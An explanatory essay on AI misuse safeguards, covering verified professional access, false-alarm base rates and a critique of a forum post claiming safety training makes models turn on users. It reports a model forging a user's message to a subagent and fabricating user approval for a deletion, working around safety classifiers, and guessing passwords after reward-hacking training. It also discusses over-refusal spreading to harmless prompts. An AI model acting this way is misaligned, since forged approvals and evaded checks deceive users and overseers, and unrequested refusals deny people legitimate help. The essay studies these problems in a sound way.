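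False context can also come from an AI agent. In one case from Anthropic's internal use, a subagent refused to post a code review because it had no instruction from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with a message written as if it came from the user. In another case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Such cases made up under 0.01% of monitored completions, and a permission check blocked the first one. They show that a safeguard should get approval directly from the person when it can, rather than rely on the conversation.

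### Verified access for professionals

The most direct way to deal with people who invent a purpose is to check who they are outside the conversation. Anthropic lets anyone use Fable 5.1 but reserves Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for individuals and organizations it has vetted. A life sciences programme already relaxes the biological safeguards for its members. The equivalent cybersecurity programme offers access to Opus 5, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos 5.1.

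When vetting lowers the share of harmful conversations in a group, more of the flags raised there are false alarms. If it reduced that share from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, fewer than 1 flag in 10,000 from the same detector would be correct. Blocking on those flags would make little sense unless the possible harm was extreme, so a looser limit for vetted users is justified. The provider can also keep a stricter limit for everyone else with less harm to the professionals who most need an exception.

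But verifying who a person is doesn't show what they are doing today. The employee in the supplier fraud would pass any identity check because they really do work in the accounts department. A vetted tester might attack a system outside the contract. Permission for a specific job, such as a list of systems the client has agreed to have tested, would help more than a general credential, provided that the client, rather than the tester, confirms it.

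Verified access also favours people backed by institutions. A hospital or a large security firm can easily show that it is legitimate. A student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a researcher in a country where the provider has few contacts may find this much harder. They would still depend on the public model and its safety margin. Verified access therefore works best alongside safe completion, which gives unverified users as much help as the provider is willing to give a stranger.

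### Could training against misuse make models too suspicious?

A more radical objection is that safeguards damage the model itself. simeon_c (2026) argues this in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, posted on the forum LessWrong after an AI system in effect refused to obey the author's cofounder. According to simeon_c, developers train models to resist persistent, sophisticated manipulation that no human could withstand, and this training makes models so paranoid about anything near a forbidden subject that they work against their own users.

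The author would remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including the filters that cut off a running agent. For biology, developers would keep the external classifiers but stop training the restrictions into the model. The author concedes that this would make attacks easier for unskilled people, but it would also spread defensive tools faster among companies, which mostly obey the law.

Part of the argument is plausible. Refusal does spread to related subjects. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained a small model to refuse political persuasion, it also began refusing most of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Filters can also provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic found rare cases in which Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers it seemed to treat as unfair.

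The post's stronger claim, that safeguards turn models against their users, has no data behind it yet. Fable 5.1 resists jailbreaks well and refuses almost no harmless single requests, which shows that robustness doesn't have to produce general suspicion. This is only a partial answer, because the claim also covers hostile actions by agents.

Another explanation for misbehaviour around cybersecurity is that training rewarded it. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use exercises showed a login screen but gave no password, so models earned rewards for guessing one. In a later test with different systems, every current Claude model tried to guess passwords in every run. This looks more like a tendency to go too far to finish a task than an aversion to a forbidden subject.

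The post also proposes that OpenAI and Anthropic estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks used closed models. The author thinks removing the built-in safeguards is an easy decision if that share exceeds half. But the figure would count only the attacks that the safeguards failed to stop. Deciding whether safeguards are worthwhile also requires estimating how many attacks they prevented or slowed, which is much harder.

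A better proposal in the post is to give models a series of tasks that move gradually from cybersecurity to unrelated subjects and measure how often the models act against the user. The author predicts a steep rise near cybersecurity, and an outside team could check this. A rise alone wouldn't show that the misuse training caused it, since faulty training exercises could also produce one. To find the cause, a developer would have to train two versions of a model on the same exercises, one with the misuse training and one without, and compare how they treat honest users.
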